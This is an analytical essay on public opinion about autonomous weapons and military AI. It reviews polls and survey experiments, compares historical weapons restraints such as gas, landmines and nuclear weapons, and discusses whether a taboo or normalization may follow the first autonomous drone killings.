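Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite polls in which most people oppose them. Public revulsion would help build a taboo and may also matter in law. The Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners argue that a weapon most people reject would violate it. Polls have mostly found opposition, but it weakens when researchers tell people that the weapon would make fewer mistakes than a human operator, or that other countries are building it.

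In a survey experiment, researchers randomly sort people into groups and give each group a slightly different scenario. The groups should be alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in scenarios is probably the reason. Political scientists had already used this method to study support for nuclear strikes.

### Opposition in simple polls

*How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that about 55% of American adults surveyed that year opposed autonomous weapons, and that active-duty soldiers were the most opposed. To check whether the campaigners' phrase "killer robots" was frightening people, Carpenter also tried a neutral name and got much the same answers.

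Films may have more influence than the phrase. In 2018, Kevin Young and Carpenter ran an experiment on science fiction and opinion, which they described on the political science site Good Authority. Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. People choose what they watch, so the films may not be the cause. If they are, some of the opposition comes from imagined attacks and does not depend on a real first use.

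Polls in other countries found similar opposition. In December 2018, 61% of nearly 19,000 people in 26 countries opposed using autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Israelis split evenly, at 41% each, and half of Indians were in favour. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that in a poll two years later, paid for by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 62% of people across 28 countries were opposed and 21% were in favour. Of those opposed, 66% thought the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures.

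The moral objection could support a taboo, while better engineering could remove the worry about technical failures. These polls cannot show which concern matters more. They also cannot separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons in general, because people who oppose all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

### Nine countries in early 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey, which asked about several military uses of AI so that people could accept some and reject others. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Everyone saw the same questions, so the survey was not an experiment.

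Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and steering drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were finding targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. Respondents also rated how much they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The table gives some of the average answers.

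| Country | Finding supply routes | Finding air strike targets | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | "Machines should never" decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
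| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. The average rating for finding air strike targets was well above the middle in every country. Campaigners seeking a taboo on targeting support systems like those reported in Gaza and Iran would therefore have little public revulsion to draw on.

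In the same survey, respondents strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death, but then on average gave a middling or favourable rating to a machine that does so. They may have accepted the principle without applying it to the case. The case was also mild, since the system was defensive and attacked "enemy units", which some respondents may have pictured as vehicles or missiles. Governments have accepted air defence on similar terms for decades. Jungherr and colleagues expect more moral opposition to an offensive weapon.

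The averages probably overstate support somewhat because they leave out some of the strongest opponents. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to rate none of the six uses. The share of people who rated none because they felt unable to judge ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France.

Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Support was highest in China and Taiwan, although people in different places may use a seven-point scale differently. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 60% of Chinese respondents had opposed autonomous weapons. Opinion there may have changed since, but the wording also differed, because Ipsos asked about weapons that choose their own targets in war and did not call them defensive.

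### General attitudes to AI

People's general view of AI predicted their support for military AI better than anything else Jungherr and colleagues measured. The survey asked whether AI would help the economy, crisis planning, political parties' communication with voters, and humanity's response to existential threats. Each extra point on this scale of benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, after controlling for the other attitudes and for age, education and gender. The corresponding figure for willingness to use military force was 0.17 points.

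Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to average support across the six uses. It was associated with lower support for the autonomous system, but a favourable view of AI was associated with higher support for that system about four times as strongly. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether using AI changes their views of AI weapons. If it does, someone who finds a chatbot useful at work may become more tolerant of these weapons without thinking about war. With more than a billion people now using AI, that could make a taboo less likely to form.

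People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it, or that they may regard AI as important. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make support rise with both perceived benefits and perceived risks.

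In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia tended to be more supportive of AI weapons. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons. Nearly all the interviews took place before the bombing of Iran began, so they provide little evidence of how people reacted to the school strike in Minab.

### When the weapon makes fewer mistakes

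Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, ran the first well-known experiment on what might weaken opposition to autonomous weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he found that Americans were more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. He concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

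Carpenter objected to Horowitz's scenarios in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). As Horowitz summarises her argument, they all came from the case for autonomous weapons, and a study of the public conscience should ask people what they think without prompting them. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that some of his respondents had read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons, though he admitted that nobody had read that they were worse. His better argument was that people who know little about a subject may have no settled opinion to measure, and that politicians and campaigners will prompt them in a real debate anyway. His convenience sample did not represent the population, but it showed the same initial opposition as Carpenter's.

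Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested the effect of mistakes more directly. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remotely piloted drone or one that chooses its own target. Some respondents read nothing about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. Others read that the risk was the same for both drones, slightly higher with the piloted drone, or much higher with the piloted drone.

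Only 7% of those who had no information about the risk chose the autonomous drone. A separate group of 300 people guessed that the autonomous drone would pick the wrong target about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%, which helps explain why so few chose it.

The researchers report the other results as odds, meaning the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds, which implies that about 13% chose the autonomous drone. When the piloted drone was slightly riskier, the odds were ten times as high as when the risks were equal, which implies that roughly 60% chose the autonomous one. A larger gap in risk made no significant further difference.

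This does not fit a taboo, because people who find an act unthinkable should not change their minds over a small difference in error rates. But two of the results suggest a moral objection. When the risks were equal, about seven in eight people still wanted a pilot, and about a third did even after reading that the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. A taboo could start from that third, though choosing a piloted drone does not prove that someone finds an autonomous one unthinkable.

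Two popular arguments for a ban, based on accountability and human dignity, had less effect. Telling people that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not increase support for the autonomous drone, even though most people in another sample thought responsibility would be harder to assign. In that sample, 41% said it was less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to, but 71% saw no difference between the two in terms of human dignity.

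The same researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment, *Mind over Metal*, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which counters the suspicion that the Boko Haram scenario had inflated support.

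### When other countries go first

If precedents affect public opinion, people should become more accepting of autonomous weapons after learning that somebody else has them. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 39% of Americans supported developing such weapons and 48% opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. The think tank Brookings found a similar shift in 2018. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) compares the Gallup result to the way American defence officials describe a race with China. Gallup does not mention randomly assigning respondents to groups, so the same people probably answered both questions and could guess the purpose of the second.

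*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) comes closer to a proper test. In an experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans, support for autonomous weapons rose among people who read that rivals were already developing them, and also among those who read that allies were. Fear of an enemy's weapons cannot easily explain why allies' development had this effect, so some respondents may have taken it as a sign that the weapons were acceptable. Competition did not change support for international limits, which suggests that people can support both the weapons and a treaty to limit them.

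All of this concerns building weapons. There seems to be no published experiment that tells people another country has already used an autonomous weapon and measures whether they then find its use more acceptable. Such an experiment could describe the same drone to everyone and randomly assign people to read one of six things:

- nothing about other countries;
- that a rival has built the drone but never used it;
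- that a rival has used it to kill soldiers, and other governments have said nothing;
- that a rival has used it in this way, and other governments have condemned the attack and imposed sanctions;
- that an ally has used it in this way, and other governments have said nothing;
- that a rival has killed the same number of soldiers with a piloted drone.

Comparing people who read that a rival used the drone with people who read only that the rival had built it would show how use affects support. The experiment includes the piloted attack because people may simply be angry with the rival, whatever weapon it chose. Everyone would also need to read the same error rate for the drone. Otherwise people might infer from the attack that the drone works well, and the experiment would measure confidence in the technology.

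Respondents should then answer separate questions about whether their own country should build the drone, whether it would be wrong for any country to use it, and whether they want a treaty. Those who want to build it but still think its use is wrong are afraid of falling behind. A precedent effect would make respondents less likely to call its use wrong, while shock at the attack would make them more likely to call it wrong and to support a treaty.

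The researchers would need about 800 people in each group, or 4,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points. Even then, they would measure only how people respond on the day they read about one attack. Normalization takes repeated use, so they would also have to vary the number of attacks people read about and question the same people again months later.

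### What people say and what governments do

Survey respondents risk nothing by choosing a drone. After a real attack, people would see pictures of the victims and hear their own party's leaders defend or condemn it. Most people also know little about the subject. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) found that in February 2026, two days before President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the government's dispute with the company.

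Answers therefore depend heavily on wording. In the Morning Consult poll, 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while another 49% wanted to research them without deploying them. Yet in the nine-country survey, conducted in the same weeks, Americans on average rated the autonomous defence system slightly above the middle of the scale. It is hard to say how firmly the people who favoured research without deployment would hold to that position after a rival's attack.

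Governments may also ignore what the public wants. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a survey, announced by the University of Maryland in August 2025, in which 74% of Americans wanted their country to work for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. The United States still voted against the UN resolution of October 2026 that called for negotiations. Few Americans are likely to choose a president based on this issue, so opposing a treaty carries little political risk for a government.

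Decision-makers are much harder to survey. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment on American service members, but it measured their willingness to work with AI-enhanced weapons, not whether they thought using them was wrong. War on the Rocks reports an experiment on automated nuclear launch that included British members of parliament. Researchers could also ask officials how much outrage they would expect if they used an autonomous weapon, since expecting outrage helped restrain Eisenhower and Dulles from using nuclear weapons.

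## When restraint forms, and how AI compares

Public opposition is only one of the conditions that might lead armies to hold back from using a weapon. The table rates eight weapons or practices on eight such conditions. The ratings are rough, and historians could dispute several of them.

| Weapon or practice | Visible harm | Clear line | Military usefulness | Fear of retaliation | Detectable use | Older rule | Organized advocates | Violations condemned | Result |
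|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas between the main powers, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Weakly | Restraint held |
| Bombing of cities, 1939–45 | Yes | No | High | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some | In words | Restraint collapsed |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1914–45 | Yes | Partly | High | Partly | Yes | Yes | Few | Strongly in 1915–17 | Restraint collapsed |
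| Blinding lasers | Only imagined | Yes | Low | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known case | Held, hardly tested |
| Nuclear weapons after 1945 | Yes | Yes | High | Yes, increasingly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No case | Restraint held |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Yes | Yes | Some | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Held for most members, now weaker |
| Drone strikes on named people | Partly | No | High | Little | Mostly | Yes | Some | Rarely | Practice spread |
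| Cyber attacks on infrastructure | Little | No | Some | Between major powers | Often late | Partly | Few | Late | Attacks continue on a limited scale |

### What each condition explains

Campaigns against a weapon are easier when people can see what it does to its victims. Landmines, gas and the atomic bomb fit this pattern. Conventional bombing is the clearest exception, because air forces carried on even though everyone could see the burning cities. Blinding lasers are another exception, because states banned them before campaigners had any victims to show.

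Civilian deaths do affect opinion strongly. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, Sukin, Allison and Herzog describe an experiment in which more than 1,000 Americans judged possible strikes in support of Japan against Russia or China. A strike likely to kill few civilians was 23 percentage points more popular than one likely to kill many, even though it was less likely to succeed (65% versus 95%). The type of weapon also mattered. When the choice was between a nuclear strike and a conventional one that was seven times as likely to fail, 76% chose the conventional strike. That is a much stronger aversion to nuclear weapons than *Atomic Aversion* found.

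The four limits that held in the table all had a clear line, and the other four had only a partial one or none. The submarine rules were precise, but they regulated how crews could sink merchant ships instead of forbidding it. A simple rule can also have complicated exceptions. The landmine treaty bans anti-personnel mines in all circumstances, but its definition excludes anti-tank mines fitted with devices that explode if tampered with.

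Governments give up a weapon more easily if it adds little or if another weapon can do the same job. Armies could accept the ban on blinding lasers because they may still use lasers to dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were both very effective and hard to replace. Nuclear weapons only partly fit this pattern, because states have kept them but have not used them since 1945. Gas is also a partial exception, because states banned it even though the mere threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot.

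Fear of retaliation can restrain an army whose enemy is able to respond in kind. It helps explain why the main powers did not use gas on each other in the Second World War, and why Italy and Japan used it on opponents who could not reply. But it did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities, though each knew the other could respond. Most states that gave up landmines did so without any such fear.

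Other governments can punish a violation only if they learn of it and know who is responsible. Doubts about who carried out cyber attacks have weakened the norms on them. Detection alone does not ensure restraint, since the Blitz and the sinking of the *Lusitania* happened even though such attacks were impossible to miss.

An older rule gives diplomats wording to copy and makes a new ban look like a smaller step. This helped with the bans on gas, expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But the submarine rules collapsed even though they had the longest history of any limit on naval warfare in the table. The United States also found a way around its own ban on assassination.

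Organized campaigners put a weapon on governments' agenda and keep it there, as they did with landmines. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch have paid little attention to depleted uranium ammunition, and governments have not held talks on banning it. Campaigners are not always necessary, though, since governments led the nineteenth-century bans on exploding and expanding bullets.

Condemnation makes a violation more damaging to the violator and signals that the rule still applies. American protests restrained German submarines for more than a year. Yet governments responded weakly to Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s and still agreed on a stronger ban soon afterwards.

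### Scharre and Lamberth's criteria

Scharre and Lamberth group the conditions for restraint into desirability, or whether states want a limit, and feasibility, or whether the limit can work. Desirability depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value, and military value counts most. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, cannot spare civilians, makes a crisis more dangerous, or threatens the political order. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether armed forces can keep to it in practice, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to agree.

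These criteria explain some agreements that the table would not. Nuclear weapons on the seabed or in orbit had harmed no one, but states banned them by treaty because they feared the instability such weapons would cause. The very complicated rules in American and Soviet missile treaties worked partly because only two countries had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. The ability to comply also explains the submarine case better than clarity does, because a navy that understood the rules perfectly could still lose submarines by following them.

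Scharre and Lamberth give condemnation and campaigners far less weight than the table does. They put fear of reprisals first, and they think it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. Their account fits the restraint on gas in the Second World War fairly well, but it fits Vietnam less well because the United States held back from using nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none. Scharre and Lamberth also accept that a government's own sense of what is appropriate can restrain it, which may explain Vietnam better.

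Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI would fail. "No AI" is less clear than "no gas", and agreeing to it would be like agreeing to "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But governments of that period limited particular products of industry, such as expanding bullets, so limits on particular uses of AI may be possible. Scharre and Lamberth advise basing early rules on what a weapon is for, as the ban on blinding lasers does, because technical details change.

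Crootof was more pessimistic about autonomous weapons. She listed eight traits of successful bans, similar to the conditions in the table, and found in 2015 that only one, an active public campaign, favoured a ban. She also argued that states would refuse a definition that covered existing air defences, while a definition limited to machines that reason almost like people would let them sign without giving up anything they have. China's 2018 proposal is an example of the narrower kind, as it left out nearly every weapon in use.

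### Which argument suits autonomous weapons

Some political scientists who want binding rules think campaigners have copied the wrong models, the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. Those campaigns could point to a recognisable object and injury. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it causes no distinctive injury. The phrase "killer robots" evokes a vivid image from science fiction, which makes the danger seem distant. This science-fiction framing has continued even after the first reported deaths. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the air defence commander in Zaporizhzhia warned that people would be living in a "Terminator" film "in a few years".

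These scholars object mainly to the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because software may improve enough to do so. They would prefer campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They would also replace the proposed ban with a duty to keep every weapon under human control, because autonomous weapons are not a distinct category. They point out that the CCW requires consensus only by tradition, so its members could in theory vote.

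Survey evidence supports only part of this advice. The experiment on an imagined drone attack in Nigeria supports the worry about errors, but most people asked about dignity saw no difference between an attack by a program and one by a pilot. The dignity argument may be more persuasive to diplomats and lawyers than to the public.

A duty of human control would also lack the advantage of a clear line. The submarine rules, which also imposed duties on crews, collapsed. The first Geneva Convention is a more hopeful precedent, because armies accepted its duties towards the wounded. But those duties did not stop an army from winning, while keeping a pilot in control can mean losing the drone wherever the enemy jams its signal.

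The prospects for a vote have not improved either, because the November 2026 mandate requires states to work "by consensus". Thirty CCW members backed a ban in 2020, and about 130 countries have now signalled support for a treaty, well over the one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. But Russia, the United States and Israel still oppose a treaty, and their opposition matters more than the number of supporters.

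### Whether anyone can detect autonomy

Even a well-worded rule may fail if nobody can tell when an army has broken it. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written by a supporter of a ban after UN talks in 2016, warns that the difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one may be a switch or a few lines of code. A government could remove the code before an inspection and restore it afterwards. Investigators can show after an attack that someone used a landmine or a blinding laser, but armies will probably hide their use of autonomy. In a Hoover Institution essay, Lena Trabucco draws a similar contrast with chemical weapons, which inspectors could count and destroy.

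This is a strong objection to any treaty that relies on inspecting weapons before a war. Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways around it:

- Inspectors could examine the software, but they would need a way to detect later updates.
- States could limit features that outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried. But Russia and Ukraine now depend on small drones and would hardly give them up.
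- Rules could cover behaviour that others can observe, such as how an unmanned warship approaches other vessels. This would not help with a decision made inside a drone.
- Governments could restrict computer chips. That seems unlikely to stop small weapons, because the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was available through resale markets, as Ruberry reports.

Autonomy does sometimes leave traces, however. According to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), investigators in Zaporizhzhia found that the drone had no antenna, and they could read its software. Nobody can steer a drone by radio if it cannot receive a signal, and a missing antenna is harder to hide than software, which a developer can encrypt. But a missing antenna is not proof by itself, and an autonomous drone could carry one that it never uses.

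A rule that every armed drone must have a working link would face a different problem, because the case for it also applies to many cruise missiles, which states have used for decades and would not agree to ban. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes a hypothetical walking robot that carries explosives to a military outpost, which has become a makeshift hospital by the time the robot arrives. The robot does not choose a target, but, as with those missiles, nobody checks the site again before it explodes.

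A duty of human control might make investigations easier in one respect. Investigators could ask the army to show which person chose the target, using records of the launch and the approval, rather than having to prove that software chose it. An army could forge these records or refuse to release them during a war, but refusing would give other governments something specific to criticise.

Norms can also survive with little or no inspection. Neither the ban on expanding bullets nor the Geneva Protocol on gas set up inspections. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is a less encouraging example. The Soviet Union joined it while building a huge secret weapons programme that lasted into the 1990s. The ban survived, but for two decades it failed to restrain one of the countries that mattered most.

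### Four uses of AI

The conditions give different answers for different military uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Visible harm | Clear line | Military usefulness | Fear of retaliation | Detectable use | Older rule | Organized advocates | Violations condemned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous killing | Looks like other drone attacks | No | High | Little | Sometimes, from wreckage | General law of war | Yes | Rarely |
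| Target selection | Yes, but with several causes | No | High | Little | Through leaks or admissions | General law of war | Few | The strike more than the software |
| AI-run cyber attacks | Little so far | No | High | Between major powers | Sometimes, by AI companies | Voluntary norms of 2015 | Few | Rarely |
| Nuclear launch | Easy to imagine | Fairly clear | Low | Yes | No | Nuclear taboo | Some | No known case |

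Autonomous killing has the largest campaign against it, but most of the other conditions for restraint are unfavourable. Jamming makes autonomy more useful every year, and neither Russia nor Ukraine can expect to prevent the other's tests by holding back. A narrower rule against machines that search for people might do better. Armies would give up less because they could keep their air defences and anti-vehicle drones, much as the ban on blinding lasers let them keep other lasers. The rule would still be hard to verify, because software that recognises trucks can be retrained to recognise people.

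The outlook for restraint is worst for AI systems that select targets. Governments openly praise them, and because a person approves each strike, it is hard to say what rule the software has broken. Harm alone may not change this. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased after the military introduced AI targeting, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The increase could have other causes, such as more strikes or riskier targets, but the findings still weaken the claim that such software protects civilians. A government can respond by promising a better version.

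AI-run cyber attacks cause too little visible harm to provoke much reaction. In their survey, Sukin and colleagues found more support for cyber operations than for any other type of attack. They suggest that opinion could change if AI-enabled attacks caused long blackouts or physical destruction. Even then, governments would probably condemn the damage rather than the use of AI, since a blackout would be just as harmful if people had done all the hacking.

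Restraint is most likely to form around nuclear launch. The rule that a person must make the launch decision is fairly simple, the nuclear taboo already sets these weapons apart, and leaders have little to gain from giving up the decision. Outsiders could not detect a violation, but a government would still have reason to comply, because a software error could destroy its own country too. Limits on AI that interprets warnings or recommends a response are much less likely, as these uses look more like target selection.

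### From one strike to a taboo or a habit

Suppose an army sends a drone with no data link to destroy military trucks on a road, and it hits a school bus instead, killing twenty children. The attack could lead towards either a taboo or normalization.

On the path to a taboo, investigators recover the drone's computer within days and show that no person chose the bus as a target. Pictures of the children spread along with this finding. The army denies that the drone was autonomous, which suggests that it expects disgrace. Within weeks its allies condemn the use of such a drone, not just the deaths, and some stop supplying parts. Over the next year or two, other governments forbid their own forces to use similar weapons, and campaigners use the case to win a treaty. The most important sign comes later, when an army that is losing a battle leaves its autonomous drones in storage. If an officer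 uses one anyway, the government punishes him or her.

On the path to normalization, the pictures spread just as widely, but the wreckage has burned and nobody can establish how the drone chose its target. The army calls the attack a tragic error and promises a software update. Its allies ask for better testing. Within a year or two, the manufacturer is advertising the drone as proven in combat, other armies have bought it, and their training manuals no longer mention a pilot's approval. After several more such attacks, journalists report the number of deaths without saying that the drone was autonomous, and governments eventually stop explaining why they use it.

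A first use may start to become a precedent or a taboo within weeks, depending on what other governments criticise. If they ask only for fewer mistakes, they have accepted that a machine may choose the target. A treaty would not be a reliable sign of a taboo, since governments could sign one that leaves out the weapons they use.

The signs since the Zaporizhzhia attack are mixed but point more towards normalization. Investigators recovered useful evidence, and people far from the war connected the deaths to the case for a treaty, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) did in India. Castellanos-Jankiewicz called for rules that go beyond the intentions of individual people. But Ukraine was testing similar drones, the Pentagon created a command for autonomous warfare in October, and in November the states in Geneva removed the word "prohibitions"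 from their plan. Most of this might have happened without the attack, so it is weak evidence of the attack's effect.

### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few to show which conditions matter. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations, and the table contains at most eight. The presence of a clear line distinguishes the successes from the failures better than any other condition, but that could be a coincidence. The cases also influenced one another. Campaigners against lasers drew on the history of gas, for example, so the two bans are not independent evidence that an older rule helps.

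Scholars choose these cases because they already know something interesting happened. They pay less attention to weapons that nobody tried to ban and to restraint that left no treaty behind. Scharre and Lamberth mention that the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from pursuing anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. A table of such cases might make campaigners and older rules look much less important.

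Hindsight affects the ratings too. Gas looks only somewhat useful now, but in 1915 generals hoped it would break the stalemate. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons looks obvious after eighty years, although Dulles tried to draw it somewhere else. The results also depend on how success is defined. Crootof lists nuclear weapons among the failed bans because states have kept them, while the table counts their non-use as a success.

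The table may also leave out the most important condition, which is that countries feel secure. From the early seventeenth century, Japan nearly gave up firearms for about 250 years. Its warrior class preferred swords, but the country also had few enemies, and it rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853. England restricted gun ownership in 1523 and reversed the policy twenty years later, when it went to war with France. More recently, some countries left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. If security matters this much, a limit on military AI could satisfy all eight conditions and still collapse when its members feel threatened.

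Scholars can reduce hindsight bias by rating weapons before they know the outcome, which is still possible for AI. Based on the ratings in the second table, human control of nuclear launch should last longer than any limit on targeting software. If the opposite happens, these conditions are a poor guide to how long restraint lasts.
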